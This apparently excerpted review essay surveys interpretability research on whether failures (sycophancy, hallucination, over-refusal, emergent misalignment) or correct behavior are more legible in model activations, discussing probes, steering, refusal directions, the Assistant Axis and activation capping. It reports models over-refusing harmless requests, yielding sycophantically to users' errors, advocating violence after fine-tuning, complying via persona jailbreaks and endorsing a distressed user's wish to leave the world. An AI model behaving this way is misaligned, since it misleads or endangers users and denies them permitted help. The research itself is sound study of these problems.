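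Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction computed from the answers alone kept 96% of the accuracy. Most of the signal therefore seems to reflect whether the answer is true as a statement, so even on TruthfulQA the probes may not detect whether it correctly answers the question. Both studies also supplied the answers, so the activations show how a model processes a misconception, which may differ from its state when it produces one.

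A model can answer incorrectly even when a probe can often recover the correct answer from its activations. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

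Most of that information was already in the output scores. The difference between the model's scores for YES and NO had an AUROC of 0.887, but it was positive for every conclusion, so the model never answered NO. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the score difference had an AUROC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the probe added almost nothing.

Villuri and colleagues also asked the small model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. The probe's AUROC was 0.70 on paths of two or three moves, but only 0.58 on long paths, which the model could not follow. A probe has little to detect when a model can't work out the answer.

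### Reading an error does not supply the answer

Roy and colleagues also tried to correct errors by adding the probe-derived direction to the activations. They tested six strengths in each model, from −3 to +3 standard deviations, and no wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. Qwen2.5-7B got nearly 200 questions wrong, so its true correction rate at any one strength is probably below about 1.5%.

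There is some reason to doubt that result, because they also found no corrections when the models sampled their answers at random, and resampling alone should correct at least a few wrong answers. The intervention also changed only one layer at one position, before the answer began. Cho and colleagues, who got a modest effect from steering, changed every position.

There is a simple reason to expect little from a fixed direction. Suppose we add αw to the last layer's activation. Ignoring the final rescaling, the log-odds of answer A over answer B change by

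α(u_A − u_B) · w

where u_A and u_B are the fixed vectors that the model uses to score the two answers. Nothing in this expression depends on the question. If w favors Canberra over Sydney when the user asks for Australia's capital, it favors Canberra just as much when the user asks for the largest city. Steering at an earlier layer can avoid this, because later layers can respond differently to each question, but only if the model has encoded something about the right answer.

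Questions that all have the same two possible answers are an exception. Villuri and colleagues' small model erred only by answering YES, so moving the threshold toward NO by a constant amount raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

However, a missing answer can't fully explain why steering fails. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied errors on medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually gets right. The model answered each question ten times, and Liu labeled a wrong answer "overthinking" if at least six of the ten were correct. The model could therefore reach the right answer to these questions.

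According to the abstract, a probe identified these errors with 71.6% balanced accuracy. In the main text, however, 71.6% is the ordinary accuracy for telling overthinking from other errors, on data where always guessing "other" would score 66.7%. The balanced accuracy is 62.3%. Telling overthinking from correct answers was easier, at 81.5%.

Liu then tried 29 settings of fixed steering on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Steering with a direction matched to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points (uncertainty range −2.8 to +2.4). Steering along the direction shared by all error types reduced it by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction reduced accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect, so the overthinking direction seems to overlap with something the model needs to answer correctly.

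Two other methods did raise accuracy. A small neural network trained to adjust the activations added 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. A majority vote over ten samples added 7.4 points without any access to the activations. The information needed to correct many of these errors was available, but a single direction was not an effective way to use it.

Vankadaru and colleagues compared steering selected neurons with controls, such as steering random neurons, in 16 combinations of model and dataset. After correction for multiple tests, targeted steering had no significant advantage in any of them. Several of these tests included fewer than 50 wrong answers, so they could have missed a modest effect.

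### Which side is more coherent

The evidence on factual errors gives no good reason to think that failures are inherently easier to read in a model's activations than correct behavior. Some of it is ambiguous, and some suggests that correct answers are easier to read.

Liu's error types illustrate the ambiguity. For each type, Liu subtracted the average activation of the errors from that of correct answers. In Llama, the three resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.82, which looks like a shared signature of error. But suppose that correct answers differ from neutral text by a shift **c**, while each type of error has its own shift of length e, all at right angles. The cosine between any two of the directions is then

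|c|² / (|c|² + e²)

and it equals 0.82 when **c** is about 2.1 times as long as e. In that case the errors have nothing in common, and correct answers are the distinctive side. Only a neutral class could decide between the two readings. In Qwen2.5-7B the average cosine was just 0.34, so whatever the types share in Llama is not a general feature of models.

Cho and colleagues found two to eight useful dimensions, but they compared correct answers only with incorrect ones, so the number of dimensions doesn't show which of the two is easier to read. The same limit applies to their intervention in five models, which swapped part of the representation between a correct and an incorrect example to see whether the predicted correctness flipped. The swap worked best with one to five dimensions.

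In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) compared correct and hallucinated responses directly. They asked ten models 200 questions about recurring events in 2020 and 2022, sampled 150 responses to each, and kept questions that a model sometimes got right. Correct responses to a question were generally closer to each other than hallucinated ones were. Hallucinated responses were still easier to recognize, since the classifier assigned them to the right class by an average margin of 0.7, compared with 0.2 for correct responses.

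These distances are between sentence embeddings that a separate model computed from the finished text, so they describe the content of the responses, not the activations that produced them. The result may also be due to the questions, since a question about one event has one right answer and many wrong ones. If the wrong responses are spread evenly over five names, two picked at random match only a fifth of the time. Sycophancy is different because only the wrong answer the user suggested counts as sycophantic.

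Ricco and colleagues also found a direction that separates correct responses from hallucinated ones. Along it, the distance between a correct and a hallucinated response was on average 7.26 times the distance within a class, up from 1.13 in the full space. The higher ratio may overstate the separation, because with at most 150 responses in 384 dimensions, a hyperplane could separate almost any labeling, and they seem to have measured the ratio on the responses used to find the direction. Their 87% accuracy on held-out responses is better evidence, but they fitted a new direction for every question and model, so the result does not establish a common direction for error.

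The closest measurement on activations comes from Liu and colleagues, who studied five vision-language models that report objects that aren't in a picture. For each component linked to these errors, they measured how activations in hallucinating cases differed from the average activation in correct cases. The effective number of dimensions (the participation ratio) averaged 2.4 to 6.8 across models, and the leading direction captured 45% to 69% of the variation, so no model had a hallucination signal close to one-dimensional.

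This is weaker evidence against a single compact signature of error than it might seem. The deviations include ordinary differences between pictures, which would raise the ratio even if every hallucination added the same shift. Liu and colleagues also report the ratio only for hallucinations, so correct answers could be just as spread out.

The steering results fit the geometry only in part. InternVL3-8B had the lowest ratio, and steering along probe directions reduced its hallucination rate by 11 points, slightly more than scaling down the components did. But the 14-billion-parameter version also had a low ratio, 3.2, and steering reduced its rate by only half a point, while scaling reduced it by 6.5. The direction that worked in InternVL3-8B may not have been specific to error. Every question asked whether an object was present, so a hallucination was always a wrong "yes". When the researchers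 pushed harder along the direction, the share of real objects that the model recognized fell from 92% to 73%, as it would if the direction mainly made the model say "no".

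## Refusal, the assistant persona and broad misalignment

In many of the comparisons so far, the failure was also unusual for the model. Duszenko's Llama model usually resisted the user, and Yuan and colleagues' models usually recommended honesty. A direction that seems to mark a failure may therefore mark a departure from default behavior, good or bad.

Refusal helps to test whether failures are easier to read because they are failures or because they depart from the model's usual behavior. Most requests in ordinary use are harmless and the model complies, so any refusal is a departure, but it is a failure only when the request is harmless. If failures are inherently easier to read, over-refusal should stand out from ordinary compliance more clearly than proper refusal does. If departures are easier to read, both kinds of refusal should stand out.

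### From one refusal direction to several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. Removing this direction largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. So a correct behavior can be highly legible, in the sense that a single direction causally controls it.

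However, the two sets of instructions differ both in what the user asks and in what the model does next. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated these two differences by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens. Activations for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused were closer to those for harmless requests it answered at the end of the instruction, but closer to those for harmful requests it refused at the end of the prompt. In these cases, the model seems to represent the request as harmless and refuse it anyway, a mismatch like the one in sycophancy.

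Zhao and colleagues also added a question to harmless requests, asking the model to say "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence about the model's judgment, because steering toward refusal might favor the word "No" whatever that judgment is.

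Other studies found that refusal has more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that the directions that control refusal fill a cone, made up of all positive combinations of several perpendicular directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and harmless requests that look dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

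Yet steering along any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unsteered models refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, adding the over-refusal direction raised these rates to 98% and 100%, and adding the hate-speech direction raised both to 100%. Some of this similarity is a ceiling effect, because directions that make a model refuse nearly everything must have similar refusal rates. The reasons the model gave did vary, and included missing information, its lack of a body and the harm a request could do. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals on safety grounds, which have separate directions and come with different explanations.

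Joad and colleagues looked for what different kinds of refusal have in common, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some dictionary entries were active in every kind of refusal, and others in only one or a few. Distinct refusal directions can therefore be different combinations of largely the same entries.

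### Over-refusal compared with proper refusal

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, used harmless tasks that the model completed as the reference class for both kinds of refusal. Their over-refusals include declining to translate a sentence or label its sentiment because it mentions violence. They computed a direction for each task, then measured how much of each set the best single direction could capture.

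| Model | Proper refusal | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

In all three models, the failure is more diffuse than the correct behavior, contrary to the original claim. The two kinds of refusal also overlap substantially. The cosine between their overall directions was 0.67 in Llama, the lowest of the three models, and 0.90 in Gemma.

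Only the Llama gap is large, and estimation noise could account for much of it. Most of the tasks that produced over-refusals in appreciable numbers supplied only 11 to 18 examples each, and the resulting shifts from the reference class were noticeably shorter than those for proper refusal. Suppose that every task really has the same shift, of length L, and that each estimate adds noise of squared length N. A single direction then captures roughly

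L² / (L² + N)

of the set. For this to equal 79.7%, N must be about a quarter of L². With the same noise and a shift half as long, the share falls to about 50%, close to the 46.9% for over-refusal. Splitting each task's refusals in two and comparing the directions from the halves would show how much of the scatter is noise.

The shorter shifts are informative, but wording could also explain them. In Llama, over-refusals lie among the completed examples of the same task, far from the refused harmful requests. But they also share that task's wording. Harmful requests use different words from the reference class, which would push them further away even if the model represented both kinds of refusal in the same way.

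Refusal is still evidence against the idea that failure itself makes a behavior easy to read. Proper refusal has a direction that controls behavior and is at least as consistent as the one for over-refusal. This evidence would fit the idea that departures from default behavior are easy to read, although refusing is itself the default for an obviously harmful request. Refusals also tend to sound alike, which may help make them easy to read as much as their rarity does.

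### A direction for the default assistant

Developers train chat models to play the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. If departures from this default character can be read in a model's activations, the default should have an identifiable position in activation space. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that position in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

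Lu and colleagues wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and hive. They combined five prompts for each role with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses per role. A language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. They dropped the responses that didn't play the role at all, averaged the activations of the rest into role vectors, and applied principal component analysis to these vectors. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance among roles.

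The leading component was nearly the same in all three models, with the roles' positions on it correlating above 0.92 between models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. Lu and colleagues then located the model's ordinary responses on the same scale. The default assistant was 3% of the range from the nearer end of the first component, compared with between 27% and 50% on the next nine.

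For their experiments, they used a simpler direction with much the same meaning, which they call the Assistant Axis:

v = (average default activation) − (average of the role vectors)

The assistant direction had a cosine above 0.71 with the leading component at the middle layer of each model. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to give themselves a human name or invent a biography, and steering further made some of them write mystical, theatrical prose.

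So the default can be legible in the activations, and correct behavior need not be merely the absence of a recognizable failure. But a score on the axis measures difference from the assistant just as well as similarity to it. The analysis also uses one average per character, so it shows where the default is but not how tightly ordinary responses cluster there.

### Drift and activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis to follow models through conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing and moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness.

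The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just said, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. A numerical summary of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the change from the previous turn. Messages that asked for a checklist or a technical explanation brought the model back.

One experiment tested whether distance from the default predicts harm. Qwen and the other models answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and were then asked a harmful one. The position of their activations along the axis in the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second. Distance from the default is therefore a fairly weak guide to failure, explaining about 15% to 27% of the variation. Activations at the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers,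 but activations far from it often led to harmless ones. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but only the demon was especially likely to give harmful answers.

It can still be useful to limit departure. Activation capping leaves an activation alone if its score on the axis is high enough and otherwise raises the score to a fixed minimum τ:

h → h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

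If v has length one and τ = 5, an activation with a score of 7 stays the same, because the minimum of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0. An activation with a score of 3 gains 2v, which raises its score to 5. Unlike ordinary steering, capping acts only when the score falls below a threshold, so it is in effect a monitor with a built-in response.

Lu and colleagues applied capping to eight adjacent layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. Their test prompts told the model to adopt a persona that would comply with harmful requests, which worked 65–89% of the time in the three uncapped models. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If the starting rates were in that range, roughly 26–35% of responses were still harmful. The reduction may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers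 chose the layers and threshold using results from the same kinds of test.

The choice of threshold is puzzling. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of scores in a large mixture of default and role-playing responses, and say that the average assistant response scores about the same. An assistant at the far end of the axis should score higher than most role-playing responses, unless they count percentiles down from the assistant end. If τ really is close to the assistant's average, capping also changes a large share of normal responses, and the stable test scores show that this does little damage.

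In one simulated conversation, Llama gradually presented itself as a distressed user's special companion and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same messages with capping, Llama recognized signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

### Why assistant-like does not mean correct

Correct behavior and failures do not simply lie at opposite ends of the Assistant Axis. Refusing a harmful request is correct behavior for an assistant, but the refusal direction barely aligns with the axis. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, compared a refusal direction with an Assistant Axis extracted in the same way as Lu and colleagues'. The cosine was −0.118 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.060 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the two directions are almost at right angles, with refusal tilting slightly away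 from the assistant end.

Other correct behaviors also don't consistently change together. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reports that steering a model to be less sycophantic did not consistently make it better at refusing harmful requests, and steering it to be more sycophantic barely changed its refusals. If good and bad behavior were opposite ends of a single scale, sycophancy and refusal should have changed together.

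Correctness could also be encoded outside the persona components, which all together accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations in ordinary chat responses. A model can answer a question wrongly or agree with a user's mistake while staying entirely in its usual character. Lu and colleagues doubt that a linear direction fully captures the assistant persona, and suspect that some of the persona is in the weights without appearing explicitly in the activations.

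### Persona vectors and emergent misalignment

A more specific approach is to find the direction of a single trait. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions extracted from descriptions of traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. Lu and colleagues, whose method builds on theirs, note that these vectors can be used to detect changes in a model's character during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset).

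To compute a persona vector, Zhong and Li wrote eight instructions that call for a trait and eight that call for its opposite, combined each with 15 questions, and kept only coherent responses that showed the intended trait. The vector is the difference in means between the two sets. They did this separately for four pairs of opposites, including callous and supportive. Steering with the two vectors in a pair had roughly mirror-image effects on hostility and emotional attunement, so the good traits were not noticeably harder to steer than the bad ones. This is to be expected when each vector contrasts a trait with its opposite rather than with a neutral class.

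Such directions attracted more interest because of emergent misalignment, the broad misalignment that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model then recommended violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humans (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice and several other kinds of data.

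Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested probes on harmful requests, offer one explanation in a 2025 paper on persona features. They propose that the model already contains a latent misaligned persona, represented by steerable directions in its activations, and that fine-tuning strengthens it. Researchers derive a persona vector from a trait they describe, whereas a persona feature is already in the model before fine-tuning. If one such feature underlies many kinds of harmful answer, broad misalignment would be an unusually compact failure.

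### A shared direction or one for each domain

The best support for a shared feature comes from comparing models trained on different bad data. Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models and used directions from one model to suppress misalignment in another. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* whether such models also rely on the same attention heads. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

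For each version, they copied the output of one head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved its activation toward the misalignment direction. Out of 368 heads, three were in the top five for all three versions. If each top five were a random draw, the expected number would be

368 × (5/368)³ ≈ 0.0009

They then restored each version's own top five heads to their original outputs during generation. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

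| Training data | No change | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, at least on the nine prompts in this test. The evidence that the direction itself is shared is weaker. Haseeb and Tahir computed all three misalignment directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical version. The three versions are light modifications of one model, so they will process the same text in much the same way. The directions, and the heads that feed them, could therefore look alike even if the versions produce misalignment differently. All three datasets also consist of bad advice, so they cover only a narrow range of the ways to cause misalignment.

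Other fine-tuning produces misalignment that stays in one area. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on good advice, such as keeping and sharing research data so that others can reproduce the results. They then asked the models about mobile apps that hold users' personal data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 12–31%. On the questions normally used to detect emergent misalignment, it stayed at or below 2% in every model, including those trained on the paper's other two subjects, animal breeding and physical risk.

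Bakman and colleagues isolated the misaligned behavior in each of the three domains as a single vector at one layer. They attribute the spillover to the original model representing questions about research data and app data similarly. Training therefore shifts both representations, and the shift triggers the learned behavior in the wrong domain.

Bakman and colleagues distinguish their effect from emergent misalignment, so these vectors don't refute the reports of a shared direction. They do show that a model can become misaligned without taking on a general misaligned persona. They also present the same difficulty as refusal. Recommending that someone keep the data is right for a laboratory and wrong for an app. If the same vector is active in both cases, it indicates the recommendation and can't by itself show whether the recommendation is wrong.

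### Dimensions of behavior and dimensions of activation

A figure of 1.63 from Domingues and colleagues could easily pass for evidence of a nearly one-dimensional misalignment direction. It describes something else. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured how much each of eight behaviors increased, among them deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hostility to humans. This gave a table with 104 rows, one for each fine-tuned model, and eight columns. The figure is the participation ratio of the correlations between the columns. The leading component accounts for 77.5% of the variation and the next two for 9.8% and 4.1%, so

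PR ≈ 1 / (0.775² + 0.098² + 0.041² + …) ≈ 1.63

With the behavior labels shuffled, the ratio was 7.38. The behaviors therefore tend to increase together, but no activations entered the calculation.

Domingues and colleagues also subtracted each dataset's average before computing the correlations, so the remaining variation is mostly between models. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible outcome), the average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. A model that is easy to corrupt will do worse on most of the eight behaviors, which pushes the ratio toward one regardless of what happens inside the model.

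Suppose that each of the eight behaviors has its own axis in the activations, that these axes are orthogonal, and that a model's susceptibility scales every shift by the same factor. The behavioral ratio is then 1, while the participation ratio of the activation shifts is 8.

Even in behavior, models with the same misalignment rate can differ substantially. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions that most studies use. In the median pair, the two models' shifts on the behavior where they differed most were 0.28 apart on the same scale, about four times what sampling noise would produce. In 63% of the pairs where this difference exceeded 0.20, that behavior was deception.

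## Explanations of the asymmetry

A good explanation mainly has to account for the sycophancy gap that Duszenko measured, which was 13.5 points in one model and 3 to 6 points in three others. It also has to allow for cases where the correct behavior was easier to read than the failure, such as the clear direction for proper refusal and the scattered activations of deceptive answers.

### Suppression

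Duszenko's own explanation is that a sycophantic model has to work against its knowledge. As an argument, it runs:

1. The model has the right answer available, and its training favors giving it.
2. To give the user's wrong answer, the model has to override the right one.
3. The override changes the activations in a similar way from one question to the next.
4. A correct reply involves no override.

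So sycophantic replies share a mark that correct replies lack.

Duszenko doesn't state premise 3, but a linear probe depends on it. If the override only lowered the score of the right answer and raised the score of the user's suggestion, the activations in the tsunami conversation would move away from "earthquakes" and toward "tidal waves". In a conversation about the heart, they would move in a different direction, and over many questions these shifts would nearly cancel. Suppression can leave a single direction only if every override shares some component, such as a general signal of conflict.

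*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes something like that signal. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its reply with the option it had not preferred, and used the activations to list words the model was disposed to say. Right after the forced choice, "BUT" ranked high on that list, although in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. Forced factual errors, such as a wrong capital city, produced other words of conflict, including "false" and "despite".

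This supports premise 3, since the same few words appeared across many different questions. But the researchers supplied the unwanted words, whereas a sycophantic model writes its own and may have nothing left to suppress by the time it does. At the end of the decisive sentence in the tsunami conversation, for example, the model already assigned a higher probability to the user's answer than to the right one.

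Duszenko predicts a larger asymmetry where the model is more confident of the right answer, because a stronger belief takes more suppressing. The signature should also be concentrated in the layers that select the answer. No one has directly tested either prediction, but the data for testing the first already exist. Duszenko asked each question ten times without pressure, so one could compare questions a model got right six times with those it got right every time.

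So far, only rough comparisons between models are available, and they give the hypothesis little support. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model has a larger gap than the 7-billion one, although the 7-billion model is probably more confident about school science. Duszenko suggests that one model may have learned to imitate their common teacher more closely than the other did. Both gaps are small enough that the reversal may not be meaningful.

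Duszenko also cites the strongest anchors as support, because those are where the Qwen models' probes outperform the text classifier. In Qwen-7B, probe accuracy rises from 72.3% to 81.8% when the minimum change an anchor must make to the share of right answers is raised from 10 points to 50. But larger effects should be easier to read under almost any explanation. In the Llama model, which has the largest asymmetry, accuracy falls slightly over the same range, from 92.8% to 90.6%.

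The hypothesis predicts that ordinary factual errors should lack the mark, because a model that doesn't have the right answer has nothing to override. Probes for errors on trivia questions are indeed weak. Liu's "overthinking" errors fit less well, since a probe could barely tell them from other errors even though the model could usually answer those questions. But the model may not have been suppressing the right answer in those cases, and no user was pressing it to say something else.

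Premise 4 is the most doubtful. In every correct reply in Duszenko's data, the model also disagrees with the user. If training has made the model agreeable, it must override its tendency to agree in order to give those replies. The hypothesis must then also assume that overriding knowledge leaves a stronger trace in the activations than overriding the tendency to agree, which is close to what it is meant to explain. Conversations in which the user suggests the right answer, or no answer, would provide correct replies without this conflict.

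### Economy of representation

A second possible explanation is based on how often each behavior occurs. A model has more features to encode than it has dimensions. It can absorb a feature that is almost always present into the average activation, because assuming the feature is there is nearly always right, but it can't do this for a rare feature. If correct behavior is nearly constant and failures are rare, only failures should get their own directions.

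The usual way to measure how much a feature tells us is its entropy. For a feature present with probability p, this is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy can't explain why failure would have a direction in the model's activations and correct behavior wouldn't. A feature present 99% of the time carries little information: its entropy is 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a feature present half the time. But a feature present 1% of the time has the same entropy, because swapping p and 1 − p only swaps the two terms. If every reply is either correct or a failure, the labels "correct" and "failure" carry the same information.

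Distance from the average activation doesn't explain the asymmetry. Suppose that 1% of replies are failures, and that each failure shifts the activations by the same vector. The average then lies 1% of the way from the correct replies to the failures, so failures are 99 times as far from it as correct replies are. That difference comes entirely from using the average as the reference point. Comparing both behaviors with a random sample of ordinary replies has the same flaw.

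What remains is sparsity, meaning that a feature is absent most of the time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed why it matters. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of n features x into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a constant that the network learns for each feature. The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance. For a feature that gets no direction, the network sets b to the feature's average value. The economy argument relies on this "absorption".

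With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When all five were always active to some degree, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call this sharing of dimensions superposition.

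The smallest version shows why sparsity matters. It has two equally important features and a single dimension to store them in. Each feature is present (1) with probability q, independently of the other, and absent (0) otherwise. The network can store one feature and replace the other with its average, for an expected loss of q(1 − q). Or it can store them in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂, which recovers both perfectly unless both are present. In that case they cancel, both outputs are zero, and the loss is 2, so the expected loss is 2q².

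| How often each feature is present | Loss if one is left out | Loss if they share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |
| 33% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1.96 |

Leaving out a feature increases the loss equally whether the feature is present 1% or 99% of the time, and the entropy is also the same. Sharing, however, works very well for rare features and badly for common ones. At 99%, adjusting b can correct the output in the usual case, but sharing then does no better than leaving one feature out. The difference arises because ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so a network does better by representing whatever is usually absent.

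This provides a mechanism for the economy argument, but it only shows that a rare failure is easy to store. The failure may still be hard to read. In the pentagon, neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a probe along one of them also picks up 31% of its neighbor's activity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that dense and important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare or unimportant ones are easier to pack together. Correct behavior is common and strongly affects the training loss, so the toy model suggests that it should have a cleaner direction than the failure, unless it is so constant that the average can stand in for it.

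The crossover at one third can't be assumed to hold in real models. Elhage and colleagues found sharp transitions between the ways of storing a feature, but say it is unclear how much their results will generalize. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) repeated the experiment in small networks with several specialized parts. Sparser features again led to more sharing, though mostly without a clear transition.

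The rarity argument makes the testable prediction that if a model fails most of the time, its correct replies should be easier to read than its failures. Refusal has a clear direction in the activations, which fits the argument because refusals are unusual. It is less clear whether sycophancy fits, because the relevant frequency is the one in training. People often agree with each other's mistakes in pretraining text, so agreeing with a falsehood may not be rare there.

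### A default that the model does mark

A circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku is a counterexample to the economy argument, which suggests that default behavior should leave little trace. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin (an invented name) plays, the model apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produces this response. They are active by default because they receive input from features that fire in any conversation between a user and the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further.

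When the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features for known people and known answers switch the "can't answer" group off, and the model outputs "Basketball". Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin conversation makes the model output a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

A similar error can happen without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to weakly activate some of the "known answer" features, even though the model lacked the answer. Suppressing those features reactivated the "can't answer" group and in some cases restored the refusal.

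Admitting ignorance, the correct behavior here, has its own readable features, and the model fails when other features suppress them. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found one direction in a model's activations for entities it recognizes and another for entities it doesn't. Steering along these directions can make the model refuse questions about things it knows or invent facts about things it doesn't.

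This refutes the simple idea that a default needs no representation. It is weaker evidence against the version based on entropy, because most of users' questions concern things the model has heard of. Known names often switch the default off, so it is far from constant, and whether it is on at a given moment is informative.

### Variety

The variety argument applies to any behavior that takes a similar form across subjects, whether or not it is a failure. A model can agree with a user or refuse a request in much the same way whatever the subject, while a correct answer about the heart has little in common with one about earthquakes. A difference in means keeps what the examples share and averages out the rest, so the behavior that varies less will have the clearer direction.

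The ten-axis example has this structure. In general, if correct replies come in k equally common kinds, each shifting the activations by the same distance along its own axis, the gap between their average score and the reference average shrinks by a factor of √k. This gives an estimate of how much variety would produce Duszenko's results. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an accuracy of 77.5% puts the class averages 1.51 standard deviations apart, and 64.0% puts them 0.72 apart. The ratio is 2.1, and its square is about 4.4. So four or five kinds of correct anchor would account for the whole difference in accuracy in the Llama model, even if the model marked both behaviors equally strongly.

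The wording of the anchors supports the same explanation. Besides "user", sycophantic anchors more often contain "correct", "options" and "answer", which fit any exam question. Correct anchors more often contain subject-specific words, such as "darwin" and "circulatory".

Sycophantic anchors vary, though. Duszenko had Claude Opus 4.5 sort them into six patterns. In 41% the model builds a plausible but false rationale, in 22% it treats the user's suggestion as a constraint to satisfy, and in 18% it expresses confusion and then gives in. Three smaller patterns make up the rest. Applying the participation ratio formula to these shares gives the equivalent of about 3.8 equally common patterns. The sentences must also vary by subject, since a false rationale about tides has to mention tides. The sorting used only the text, and the activations may be more uniform than the sentences.

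Differences in variety account for the remaining failures better than the other explanations do. Proper refusal is a correct behavior, but it repeats one form and has a clear direction. Genuine agreement is also correct, and it is as uniform as sycophantic agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues could recognize the two equally well. Deceptive and hallucinated answers take more forms than honest and correct ones, and their activations were more scattered.

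However, researchers can easily decide which behavior is "uniform" after seeing the result. To test the argument, they would have to measure variety in advance, for instance by how much the texts differ, and then predict the gap in readability.

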